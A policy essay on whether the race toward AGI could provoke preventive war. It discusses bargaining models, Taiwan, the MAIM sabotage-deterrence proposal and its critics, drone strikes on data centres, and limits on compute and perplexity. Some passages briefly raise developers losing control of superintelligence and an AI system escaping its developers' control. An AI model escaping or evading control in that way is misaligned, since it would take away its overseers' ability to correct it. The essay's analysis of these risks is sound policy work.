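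War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* goes further and denies that arms races cause war. It argues that every war after a build-up happened because the side that was attacked was weak, so the United States and its allies should arm without hesitation. Disputes escalated more often after arms races in all four counts, so the data don't support this view, but they can't refute it either because of the missing disputes. Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is a harder case for the argument. The United States had a much larger economy, was building a much larger navy, and had just cut off most of Japan's oil. Japanese leaders attacked a stronger country because they expected to be even weaker if they waited.

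### Why a state might fight rather than fall behind

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments ever go to war. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be a peaceful division that both would prefer to fighting. One of his answers was that a state growing stronger can't promise not to use its future strength. Robert Powell argued in 2006 that this problem lies behind many wars, and that large, rapid shifts in power make it worse.

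In a simple example, two states divide one unit of value in each of ten rounds and can fight in any round. War costs each state one unit, and the winner takes everything from that round on. The declining state has a 50 percent chance of winning now, but only a 10 percent chance from the next round on.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect half of the ten units minus the one unit it loses by fighting, or 4. If it waits, the most it can get in this round is the whole unit. Fighting in the next round would give it 10 percent of nine units minus 1, or −0.1, so it would do better to let the rising state keep all nine, which leaves it with at most 1 in total. Even if the declining state were the tougher negotiator, it could keep only 1.9 of the nine later units, because the rising state could get 7.1 by fighting. Its total would then be 2.9, still less than 4.

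The rising state doesn't want this war. It can also expect only four units from fighting now, so both sides would be better off with five each. To offer that split, the rising state would have to let the declining state have the first unit and promise it four of the next nine. But once the rising state is stronger, it can take all nine. The declining state knows that nothing will hold the rising state to its promise then, so it attacks even if the promise is sincere.

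Two changes to the example can keep the peace. The first is to make war more destructive. If war reduces each side's payoff by 5, as it might between nuclear powers, the declining state gets 0 by fighting and as much as 1 by waiting, so it waits. Any reduction above 4 is enough to produce this result.

The other change is to slow the shift, so that the declining state's chance of winning falls by five percentage points a round and reaches 10 percent only in the ninth. Fighting again lowers its expected gain by 1 unit. If the state waits, it can get the first unit and still expect 3.05 from fighting in the second round, a total of 4.05. That is slightly more than the 4 it would get by fighting at once, so the rising state can prevent war by giving up nearly all of the first unit. It can do the same in every later round. The declining state ends up just as weak as in the faster shift, but it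 never loses so much in one round that the rising state can't compensate it.

Bostrom's question about how long the takeoff will last therefore matters for keeping the peace as well as for who gains power. A takeoff lasting decades would leave time for bargains of this kind, but one lasting months might not.

The states in the example care only about their share. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* applies Fearon's reasons for war to rapid AI progress and also considers national pride, which could make leaders refuse to give up any sovereignty even when coordination requires it. Pride would rule out some of the deals that could prevent a war, though it would not be enough to start one alone.

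### How likely a preventive attack is

In the RAND paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to AGI. They examine three scenarios in which pressure to act early could lead to war, and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms.

Their estimate depends on four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from the paper:

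- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect
- how well an attack would work
- what it would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway, either as a war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger

A rough calculation shows how the four fit together. Suppose a leader thinks that domination by a rival with AGI would be as bad as a nuclear war. Bombing the rival's data centres is then worth the risk only if

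chance of domination × chance that the attack prevents it > added chance of nuclear war

If a leader puts the chance of domination by a rival at 30 percent and thinks an attack has a 20 percent chance of preventing it, the attack makes sense only if it raises the chance of nuclear war by less than 6 percentage points. A leader who thinks nuclear war with the rival is coming anyway will see little added danger in an attack, and so will be more likely to think it makes sense.

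An attack on an American or Chinese AGI programme would do badly on this test because it might only gain time. It could destroy chips, but the researchers would still know their methods, and the developer could keep copies of its models elsewhere. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq responded with a larger, secret nuclear programme. The United States and China can also retaliate with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless, and a data centre looks far more harmless than a missile base. In the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites but decided against it, even though China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons.

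Leaders' beliefs matter most for the first variable. According to Burdette and Demelash, an attack is most likely if leaders think AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, as most technologies have, leaders will think they can catch up. Leaders who doubt that AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent also have less reason to attack.

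In the ten-round example, the declining state can have reason to fight even if it thinks the sudden shift is unlikely, provided the cost of war is low. If the shift doesn't happen, the state keeps its 50 percent chance of winning, and waiting gives it 4.5. If the shift happens, waiting gives it 1. Fighting gives it 4 either way, so it should fight if it puts the chance of the shift above 14 percent. If war costs 3 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 33 percent. High costs can therefore preserve peace when leaders are somewhat alarmed about AGI, but this effect weakens as their alarm grows.

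Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Convincing leaders that AGI will change the world makes a preventive attack more likely, but failing to convince them leaves them unprepared for AGI. Rendall and colleagues describe the same trade-off. Politicians who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it.

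Uncertainty has a similar double effect. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on earlier power shifts and the spread of nuclear weapons, suggests that not knowing what AGI can do might make the pressure to act early especially strong. It might also discourage leaders from taking a great risk to avert a danger whose size and timing they can't estimate. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether a leader plans for the worst case or needs proof before acting.

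### Attacking to keep a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one, even though the state that is behind seems to have more to fear. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, while a state that is behind has to act on a forecast. The leading state may also be able to attack more effectively. It faces a decline too, because its advantage ends when the rival catches up.

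In the ten-round example, a state with a 90 percent chance of winning now, and a 50 percent chance from the next round, gets 8 by fighting now and 4.5 by waiting until the rival can demand an equal share. It therefore gets 3.5 more by fighting than by waiting, compared with 3 more for the declining state in the original version, even though its decline would leave it equal to its rival.

The obvious precedent, the four-year American monopoly on the atomic bomb, counts against this prediction, since it passed without an attack on the Soviet Union. But the United States had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army might have responded to an attack by overrunning western Europe. A rival facing an AGI monopoly might be less able to retaliate than the Soviet Union was, or it might still have its nuclear weapons, which would make attacking it far more dangerous than attacking the Soviet Union would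 have been in 1946. There may also never be a clear period in which only one side has AGI, because the best Chinese models are only months behind American ones.

### Reasons to fear a greater danger

Patell and Guest note that writers disagree sharply about how likely a preventive war over AI is. The more worried writers mostly accept that such a war would normally be irrational, but they expect the circumstances to be extraordinary.

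Rendall and colleagues think either side might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, just as the United States risked it in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. This would be especially likely if the rival's AI had obviously begun to improve itself rapidly. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy later put the odds of war in that crisis at between one in three and even. He accepted those odds over missiles that would not have allowed the Soviet Union to dominate the United States, which suggests real leaders might not respect the 6 percent limit in the calculation above. But Kennedy also chose a naval blockade over the air strikes several advisers wanted, and then made a deal.

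Some specialists already discuss attacks on data centres as a policy option. Jacob Stokes of CNAS has written that in an extreme case the US government should consider military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, including preventive strikes before China develops it, though officials would have to weigh the risk of a general war. Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. This is evidence that armed forces consider data centres worth attacking, but it doesn't show that a state would start a war to destroy them, because Iran was already fighting the United States.

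A government that takes AGI seriously may also make its programme easier to attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that the secrecy needed to keep out spies would probably concentrate the work in a few places, so a single strike could do more damage. To avoid such a strike while racing ahead, the United States would have to hide its progress from China or let China believe it could still win. The second option requires a race so close that either side could lose by slowing down for safety.

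War might also begin with something smaller than an air strike. *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* discusses an old worry that nuclear weapons make limited wars more likely by making total war less likely. The strategist B. H. Liddell Hart wrote in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb increased the possibility of limited aggression, and Glenn Snyder developed the idea in 1961. A state that feels safe from nuclear attack may be more willing to sabotage a rival's power supply or hack its training runs, assuming that nobody would start a nuclear war in response. Each step may be too small to justify retaliation by itself. Burdette and Demelash can therefore be right that deliberate war is unlikely, even if the risk of unintended war is higher.

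### Making an attack less useful

Governments can make preventive attacks less tempting by making them less likely to succeed. Burdette and Demelash recommend "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers" if AGI turns out to need very large amounts of compute. If better protection cut the chance of success in the calculation above from 20 to 5 percent, an attack would make sense only if it raised the chance of nuclear war by less than 1.5 percentage points.

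Frelinger and Mueller (2026) turn this into a broader plan in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new enemy capabilities, whether or not it wins the race and however fast the race goes. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise favors resilience, restraint and mutual assurance over threats of preventive war.

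Protecting computing infrastructure from attack also has drawbacks. It takes years, and a rival that sees bunkers under construction may decide to attack before they are finished, or conclude that their owner is preparing to race without interference. Spreading a training run over many sites makes it harder to destroy, but also harder for anyone else to inspect. Protection is most reassuring when both sides have it and neither is about to gain a decisive lead, but that is also when a preventive attack is least likely.

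### Taiwan

Taiwan is where competition over AI could most easily add to an existing danger of war. China claims the island and has not ruled out force, and the United States might defend it. Taiwan also makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war.

American export controls have changed what each side would lose in a war over Taiwan. When Chinese companies could buy freely from TSMC, an invasion would have cut off their own supply along with everybody else's. Now that they can't legally buy the best chips, they have less to lose, while American companies still depend on Taiwan. A country that fears being cut off from a vital import also has a reason to fight before the shortage gets worse, as Japan did in 1941.

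But chips, unlike the oil a navy burns, keep working for years. If a blockade stopped all production of AI chips for a year, American companies would have about 40 percent of the compute they could otherwise have expected, given how fast sales have been growing. They would still have far more than China, which makes too few chips of its own to close the gap quickly. Chinese companies would suffer too, perhaps more than American ones, because they still use smuggled and rented hardware that depends on TSMC.

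Invading Taiwan would be unlikely to give China working chip factories, because they need Dutch machines, foreign materials and engineers who might flee or refuse to work. Seizing the island is therefore a poor way to win a long AI race. It would be more attractive to a government that believed the United States was close to a decisive advantage and needed another year of new chips to reach it. A blockade would then be a preventive attack on the American AGI programme, carried out by cutting off its chips rather than by striking American territory. Beijing's reluctance to accept American chips suggests that it doesn't hold that belief now.

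War on the Rocks argues instead that American caution about arming Taiwan would tempt Beijing to seize the island or its outlying territories before anyone could respond. That could be true even if AI plays no part in Beijing's thinking. But arming Taiwan takes years, and Beijing may conclude that its chance to act is running out, just as it would if the United States built bunkers around its data centres. The size of the build-up may matter less than how long Taiwan remains exposed during it.

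### Crises that move too fast

Most of the discussion so far concerns preventive attacks, which leaders can consider for months. In a pre-emptive attack, a state strikes because it believes the other is about to. Even AI short of AGI could make pre-emptive attacks more likely in a crisis, whether over Taiwan or something else.

Fearon's other main explanation for war is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reason to bluff about them. AI adds to this problem because it is hard to count. Suppose two states are again dividing ten units, and each would lose 1 unit by fighting, whoever won. One thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, and the other thinks it has a 60 percent chance. The first expects 6 units from war and the second expects 5, which add up to 11, so no division of ten can satisfy both. If they agreed on each side's chance of winning,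 they could find a division that did. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its forces. The attacker can't easily correct the mistake, because revealing the attack would allow the victim to repair the damage.

If war does 5 in damage to each side, the same two states expect only 2 and 1 from fighting, and many divisions would suit both. Nuclear weapons therefore protect against this kind of error as well, as long as leaders have time to remember the damage, but Rendall and colleagues worry that they won't. As military operations speed up, leaders have less time to decide, and they may have to rely on AI to sort through large amounts of data, some of it planted by the enemy or a third party. Rendall and colleagues also fear that a state losing ground might let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear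 weapons. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as the "dead hand", to ensure retaliation if its leaders were killed.

An AI could also help by quickly recognising a false alarm, which would give leaders more time, and it wouldn't panic. But it may miss things that people understand intuitively. The strategist Kenneth Payne, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, suggests that a system built to assume perfectly rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

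AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not start a nuclear war any time soon, and that the danger lies with people. If that is right, the agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans involved in military decisions addresses only part of the problem. A president could still have to decide within a few minutes, relying entirely on software for information about the attack. A president who has believed for years that the other side's AI could disarm the country without warning could also be the one deciding what to do when the screens go dark.

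## Threats of sabotage as a deterrent

Fear of a preventive attack could also keep the peace if it discouraged states from seeking dominance in the first place. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses this idea to describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to gain a monopoly on superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta.

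### Why states might sabotage each other

A government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has reason to fear that the rival may use the system to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, itself included. Hendrycks and colleagues expect powerful states to disable such a project rather than accept either risk. They think the United States and China are already in this position, without any treaty, because AI projects are fairly easy to spy on and disrupt. Once both governments understand this, neither should start a bid for dominance that it expects the other to sabotage.

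*Superintelligence Strategy* aims above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Its example is 10,000 copies of an AI that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if the copies made progress only ten times as fast, they would complete a decade of AI development in a year. According to the paper, developers who tried this at full speed would probably lose control, but officials afraid of a rival might accept a risk of 10 percent or more. For comparison, before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

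Hendrycks and colleagues don't think a voluntary pause would work, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and nobody could check who was complying. They also reject the kind of Manhattan Project for AGI that the U.S.-China commission recommended to Congress, because satellites would easily spot it and China would not wait for it to succeed. Their wider strategy includes chip controls, mainly to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

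States would carry out the threat in steps, known as an escalation ladder:

- spying on the rival's project
- secret sabotage that slows the work or spoils its results
- open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply
- physical strikes on the same targets
- wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. To keep the threats from starting a war, they want governments to explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a larger attack. They would put large data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos. Inspections would help states avoid attacking a site that only runs chatbots. An AI inspector might one day examine a site's code and report only whether the site was building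 a forbidden system, which would protect the owner's secrets.

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose an understanding between states to leave their data centres exposed to sabotage, similar to the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. They add that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, and that rivals could sabotage it during construction.

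This is the opposite of RAND's advice to disperse and harden data centres. Which approach is safer depends on how much exposure changes the leader's behaviour. The earlier calculation multiplied a 30 percent chance of domination by a 20 percent chance that an attack would prevent it, giving a limit of 6 percentage points on the added risk of nuclear war. Suppose exposing data centres raises the attack's chance of success to 60 percent. If exposure also makes the leader cautious enough to reduce the chance of domination to 5 percent, the limit drops to 3 points and an attack becomes less tempting. If the chance of domination falls only to 15 percent, the limit rises to 9 points.

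### What a racing state stands to lose

The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two differ on every condition that made nuclear deterrence work.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | Devastating retaliation after an attack | Sabotage before a project succeeds |
| Whether it can see the forbidden act | Sensors detect missile launches | Much of the work is hidden inside companies and computers |
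| Whether the red line is clear | Yes, a nuclear attack | Disputed, because AI takes over research gradually |
| Whether the damage lasts | Yes | Possibly only for months |
| Whether the threat is believable | Yes, if enough weapons survive a first strike | Doubtful, if the saboteur fears retaliation |

MAIM deters mainly by denying the racing state its project, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens punishment. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, doubt that this is enough, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) quote this objection in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and respond to it and several others.

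A simple example shows how strong the objection is. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to a state and an attempt to build it costs 10. If sabotage works 80 percent of the time, the state can still expect to gain 10 by trying. Sabotage alone would deter the state only if it worked more than 90 percent of the time. But with an 80 percent success rate, the state would expect to lose 6 if each successful act of sabotage also did 20 worth of damage elsewhere.

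*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that if saboteurs can't make a project's failure nearly certain, they have to threaten broader punishment, which is more likely to lead to war. Abecassis notes that caution might still deter leaders, who may not want to risk a huge investment on a small chance of success even if the average outcome looks good.

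Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might avoid the most dangerous methods if its rivals targeted those first. They also think critics rely too much on the comparison with nuclear deterrence. MAIM is meant to stop a project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme, so it doesn't require weapons that can survive a first strike. The victim also doesn't need to know who attacked it, because a developer who expects sabotage has reason to hold back regardless of who might carry it out.

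Iran's example is not very encouraging. Years of sabotage did not prevent open war in 2026, and Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### Whether anyone could see the red line

An AI breakthrough is harder to detect than a missile launch, and analysts could easily miss one or see one that isn't there. Jason Ross Arnold gives examples of both errors in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and prepare to sabotage it. Or they might count the chips correctly but overlook a powerful new algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a strong model that had needed much less hardware than its American competitors. However, R1 narrowed the American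 lead without overturning it, and it is less dangerous to overlook a rival catching up than one pulling away.

Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose 5 percent of large AI projects are such bids, and analysts flag 90 percent of them but also 10 percent of the harmless projects. Only about a third of the flagged projects would be real bids. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recalls that he, Rehman and Mueller feared this kind of uncertainty would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

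Spying to get better information could itself provoke a rival, because a spy who can find out how close a laboratory is to superintelligence may also be able to steal its methods. Inspections would be less provocative, but Abecassis points out that the argument for them is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to make that threat.

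Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for inspections and communication would reduce the danger. The problem would indeed exist without MAIM, but mistaken suspicions will do more harm if a state is prepared to attack because of them.

Even with perfect information, governments would have to agree on which AI developments justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that AI has no equivalent of a nuclear launch. A state can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the red line. They expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. But automation is gradual, as the rising success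 rate of OpenAI's research agents shows, and it isn't obvious what success rate should lead China to attack.

Abecassis also thinks a state that waited for fully automated research would have almost no room for error. A ban on the abilities that make such research possible would be hard to keep narrow, because a model that gets better at programming in general also gets better at AI research. Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the amount of compute in one place. Rivals could monitor those more easily, but everyone would have to give up or delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

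According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that "AGI" would be too vague a threshold. Their example also leaves out the problem of detection, since everybody would notice if the power grid failed, but a government might not know that its rival had crossed a red line on automated research.

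### Whether sabotage would work, and whether anyone would dare

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay AI projects rather than stop them. Developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the AI war games Abecassis had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, which slowed both but never halted either. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could rebuild its data centres or move training elsewhere.

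Hendrycks and Khoja think such a recovery would be difficult. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and powerful states could block the supply of new chips for months or years. MAIM would also need to work for only some years, until states could replace it with agreements they can verify.

A state trying to prevent superintelligence altogether would have to repeat its sabotage indefinitely, but one trying only to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead would need to cause a delay about as long as that lead. Because the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, setting American developers back six months could erase most or all of their advantage. The United States would then have the same reason to sabotage China, much as in the war games.

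Critics also doubt that a state would carry out its threats. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A racing state that reached superintelligence before the attack might also be able to prevent it. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the first Trump administration left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so even a cyberattack would be a great risk for China. Most people also regard AI training as ordinary business and would see an attack on a data centre as an outrage.

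Hendrycks and Khoja expect this attitude to change as governments come to understand superintelligence, just as they came to accept nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They see sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total dominance, which they consider the real aggression. They add that intelligence agencies and military hackers need little persuasion to prepare for sabotage because they already do such work against rivals.

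Secret sabotage is a believable threat because the saboteur can deny it, but it may not delay a project for long. Missile strikes could do much more damage, but the threat is harder to believe because a nuclear-armed victim might retaliate. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on a form of attack that does lasting damage without starting a war, and nobody has shown that one exists.

### Data centres as targets in the Gulf war

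The 2026 war with Iran provides some evidence about how long physical damage lasts. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran responded with drones and missiles against targets across the Gulf. Amazon confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a drone landing nearby had damaged one in Bahrain, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

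Amazon divides its Emirati region into three zones so that the others can take over if one fails. Iranian drones knocked out two of them, and several banks, payment companies and a delivery app reported disruptions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iran struck an Amazon facility in Bahrain again on 1 April, and Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire there, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had destroyed more Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain, but Altawell (2026), in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, reported that nobody could independently verify this.

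More than six months after the first attack, damaged sites in both countries were still mostly offline and Amazon had given no date for finishing repairs, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that data centres are vulnerable, and suggests that a few drones can cause a delay as long as the American lead over China. Repairs might go faster in peacetime, though, since fighting flared up again in July. The effects elsewhere were small because Amazon's customers could move their data to other regions. A company training a frontier model might find it harder to move, since it would need tens of thousands of spare chips elsewhere.

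AI was at most part of Iran's reason for the attacks. Iran's Fars news agency said that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site for supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Fortune (2026) reports that the American military runs some of its computing on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks. But the United States normally requires military data to stay in the country or on its bases, and legal researchers quoted by Georgia Tech knew of no exception for the Gulf. heise online's *Iran* warns that Iran may have offered its explanation only afterward, to justify accidental hits. None of Iran's stated reasons concerned a race to superintelligence, so the attacks are not an example of MAIM.

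About a week after Iran's first drone strikes on computing sites, an American-Israeli missile also hit one, the digital security centre of Sepah Bank in Tehran, because of the bank's alleged military ties, according to Asia Society. Legal scholars told The Intercept (2026) that a commercial cloud can become a military target if armed forces depend on it. As armed forces use more AI, more data centres will meet that condition. This makes MAIM's warnings harder to interpret, because a strike meant to stop an AGI project could look like the start of an ordinary war.

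The danger may also deter investors. OpenAI was supposed to be the first tenant of a huge new data-centre complex in Abu Dhabi, but by September it had not signed a lease and the deal seemed to have stalled. OpenAI has not explained the delay, so the attacks may not be the cause.

### Restraint and resilience instead of threats

Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM called Resilient Equilibrium. Under it, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and would show restraint in using new AI capabilities. They would watch each other's progress closely and keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, they would make themselves harder to hurt by dispersing, hiding and defending their data centres, improving cybersecurity and preparing society to keep functioning during disruptions. Each would also keep the ability to retaliate,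 so that neither could expect a surprise attack to go unpunished.

Mazarr considers this closer to Cold War logic than MAIM is. Nuclear peace depended on both sides knowing that a first strike would not disarm the other, whereas MAIM requires both to be ready to strike first.

The proposal assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and that each advance will take years to turn into power. A state would then never face a single moment when it had to attack or submit. The greater danger would come from a growing number of separate incidents, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen or a system escaping its developers' control, and bombing a rival's data centres would do little to prevent them.

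The mixed results of OpenAI's research agents support the idea of uneven progress, but the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic seems to weaken the assumption of slow progress. Mazarr accepts that a sudden breakthrough could tempt states to attack. A promise not to attack would matter most in that situation, but states would also find it hardest to keep then.

Two parts of the plan also conflict, because if both countries hide their data centres, each will know less about what the other is doing. Wildeford and Delaney describe a far more aggressive policy in which the United States would also harden its AI programme and make it difficult to observe, while threatening massive retaliation for any sabotage and keeping open the possibility of outright victory. The two policies could look much the same to Beijing. The main visible difference would be the promise of restraint in Mazarr's plan,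 and Mazarr admits that the two governments trust each other too little to rely on promises alone.

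## What would make mutual restraint hold

Governments that distrust each other can still limit AI together if each has reasons to comply and can check that the others are complying. They have to agree on what to limit, detect a breach early enough to respond, make breaches unprofitable, and share the benefits with those who hold back. If the race is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, these measures don't have to work perfectly. They only have to make each side confident enough that the other will hold back.

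### Two nuclear precedents

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's atomic energy commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of the nuclear industry, starting with the uranium mines. A state that secretly built a bomb would be punished, and no great power could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its own bombs once the controls were working.

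Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, banning and destroying the bombs before setting up controls. Baruch's order would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors when only the United States had the bomb, while Gromyko's would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what Stalin was building. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect because it needed Soviet consent. The two sides disagreed about who should be exposed while the controls were being set up, so better inspections alone would not have saved the plan.

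The treaty on intermediate-range missiles that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987 did much better. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. They exchanged lists of missiles and sites, allowed inspections at short notice, and let inspectors watch the gates of one factory in each country around the clock. The Soviet factory made a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like a banned missile's, so the Americans X-rayed containers leaving the factory. Because the treaty banned the whole class, finding a single missile was enough to prove a breach.

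Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew.

Vaynman and Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where effective inspections would reveal too much. Inspectors could use an X-ray to tell two missiles apart without learning how either worked, but AI has no equivalent yet. Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI recognisable, for example with watermarks or distinct hardware. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would enforce these standards. Companies would have a reason to join because governments might pay more for compliant products and shut other sellers out of their markets.

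Being able to tell a rival's civilian data centres from its military ones could ease the security dilemma. It would do less to restrain a race to AGI, since a general system sold as an office assistant might still be able to design weapons.

### Limits on training compute

The simplest thing to limit is the number of calculations used to train a model. Inspectors can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. At a realistic efficiency, an Nvidia H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so 30,000 of them would take a little over three months to perform 10²⁶ operations. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump later revoked, required developers to report training runs larger than that.

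A cap on training compute at 10²⁶ FLOP would already miss much of the frontier. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in December that most of the Claude models released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less compute than this, often much less.

Better algorithms also weaken any fixed cap on training compute. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a training run at the cap would achieve what once took eight times as much compute. To hold capabilities steady, governments would have to cut the cap by seven eighths in that time. Each cut would bring more universities and small companies under the rules and give inspectors more sites to visit.

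Developers can also improve a model after pretraining. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that lawmakers were relying on the growth of pretraining just as companies were turning to models that reason at length before answering. Evidence at the time suggested that pretraining was reaching its limits. Pretraining has since sped up again at OpenAI, so a useful limit would have to cover both pretraining and later improvements.

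### Limits on how well a model predicts text

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting a measure of the model itself, its perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average these values. The average is called log-perplexity or loss, and a lower number means better predictions.

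The table uses figures from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The middle column converts them into a typical probability, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What the models could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Produce groundbreaking mathematics |
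| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown, though Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

Small improvements in prediction have come with large and unexpected new abilities. Pachocki thinks that as soon as 2027, AI could produce many advances in pretraining, faster than researchers learn to monitor the results. He wants developers to agree on a level they will not pass until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

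OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman (30 November), proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They argue that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and say that OpenAI put itself at a real competitive disadvantage in September by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models.

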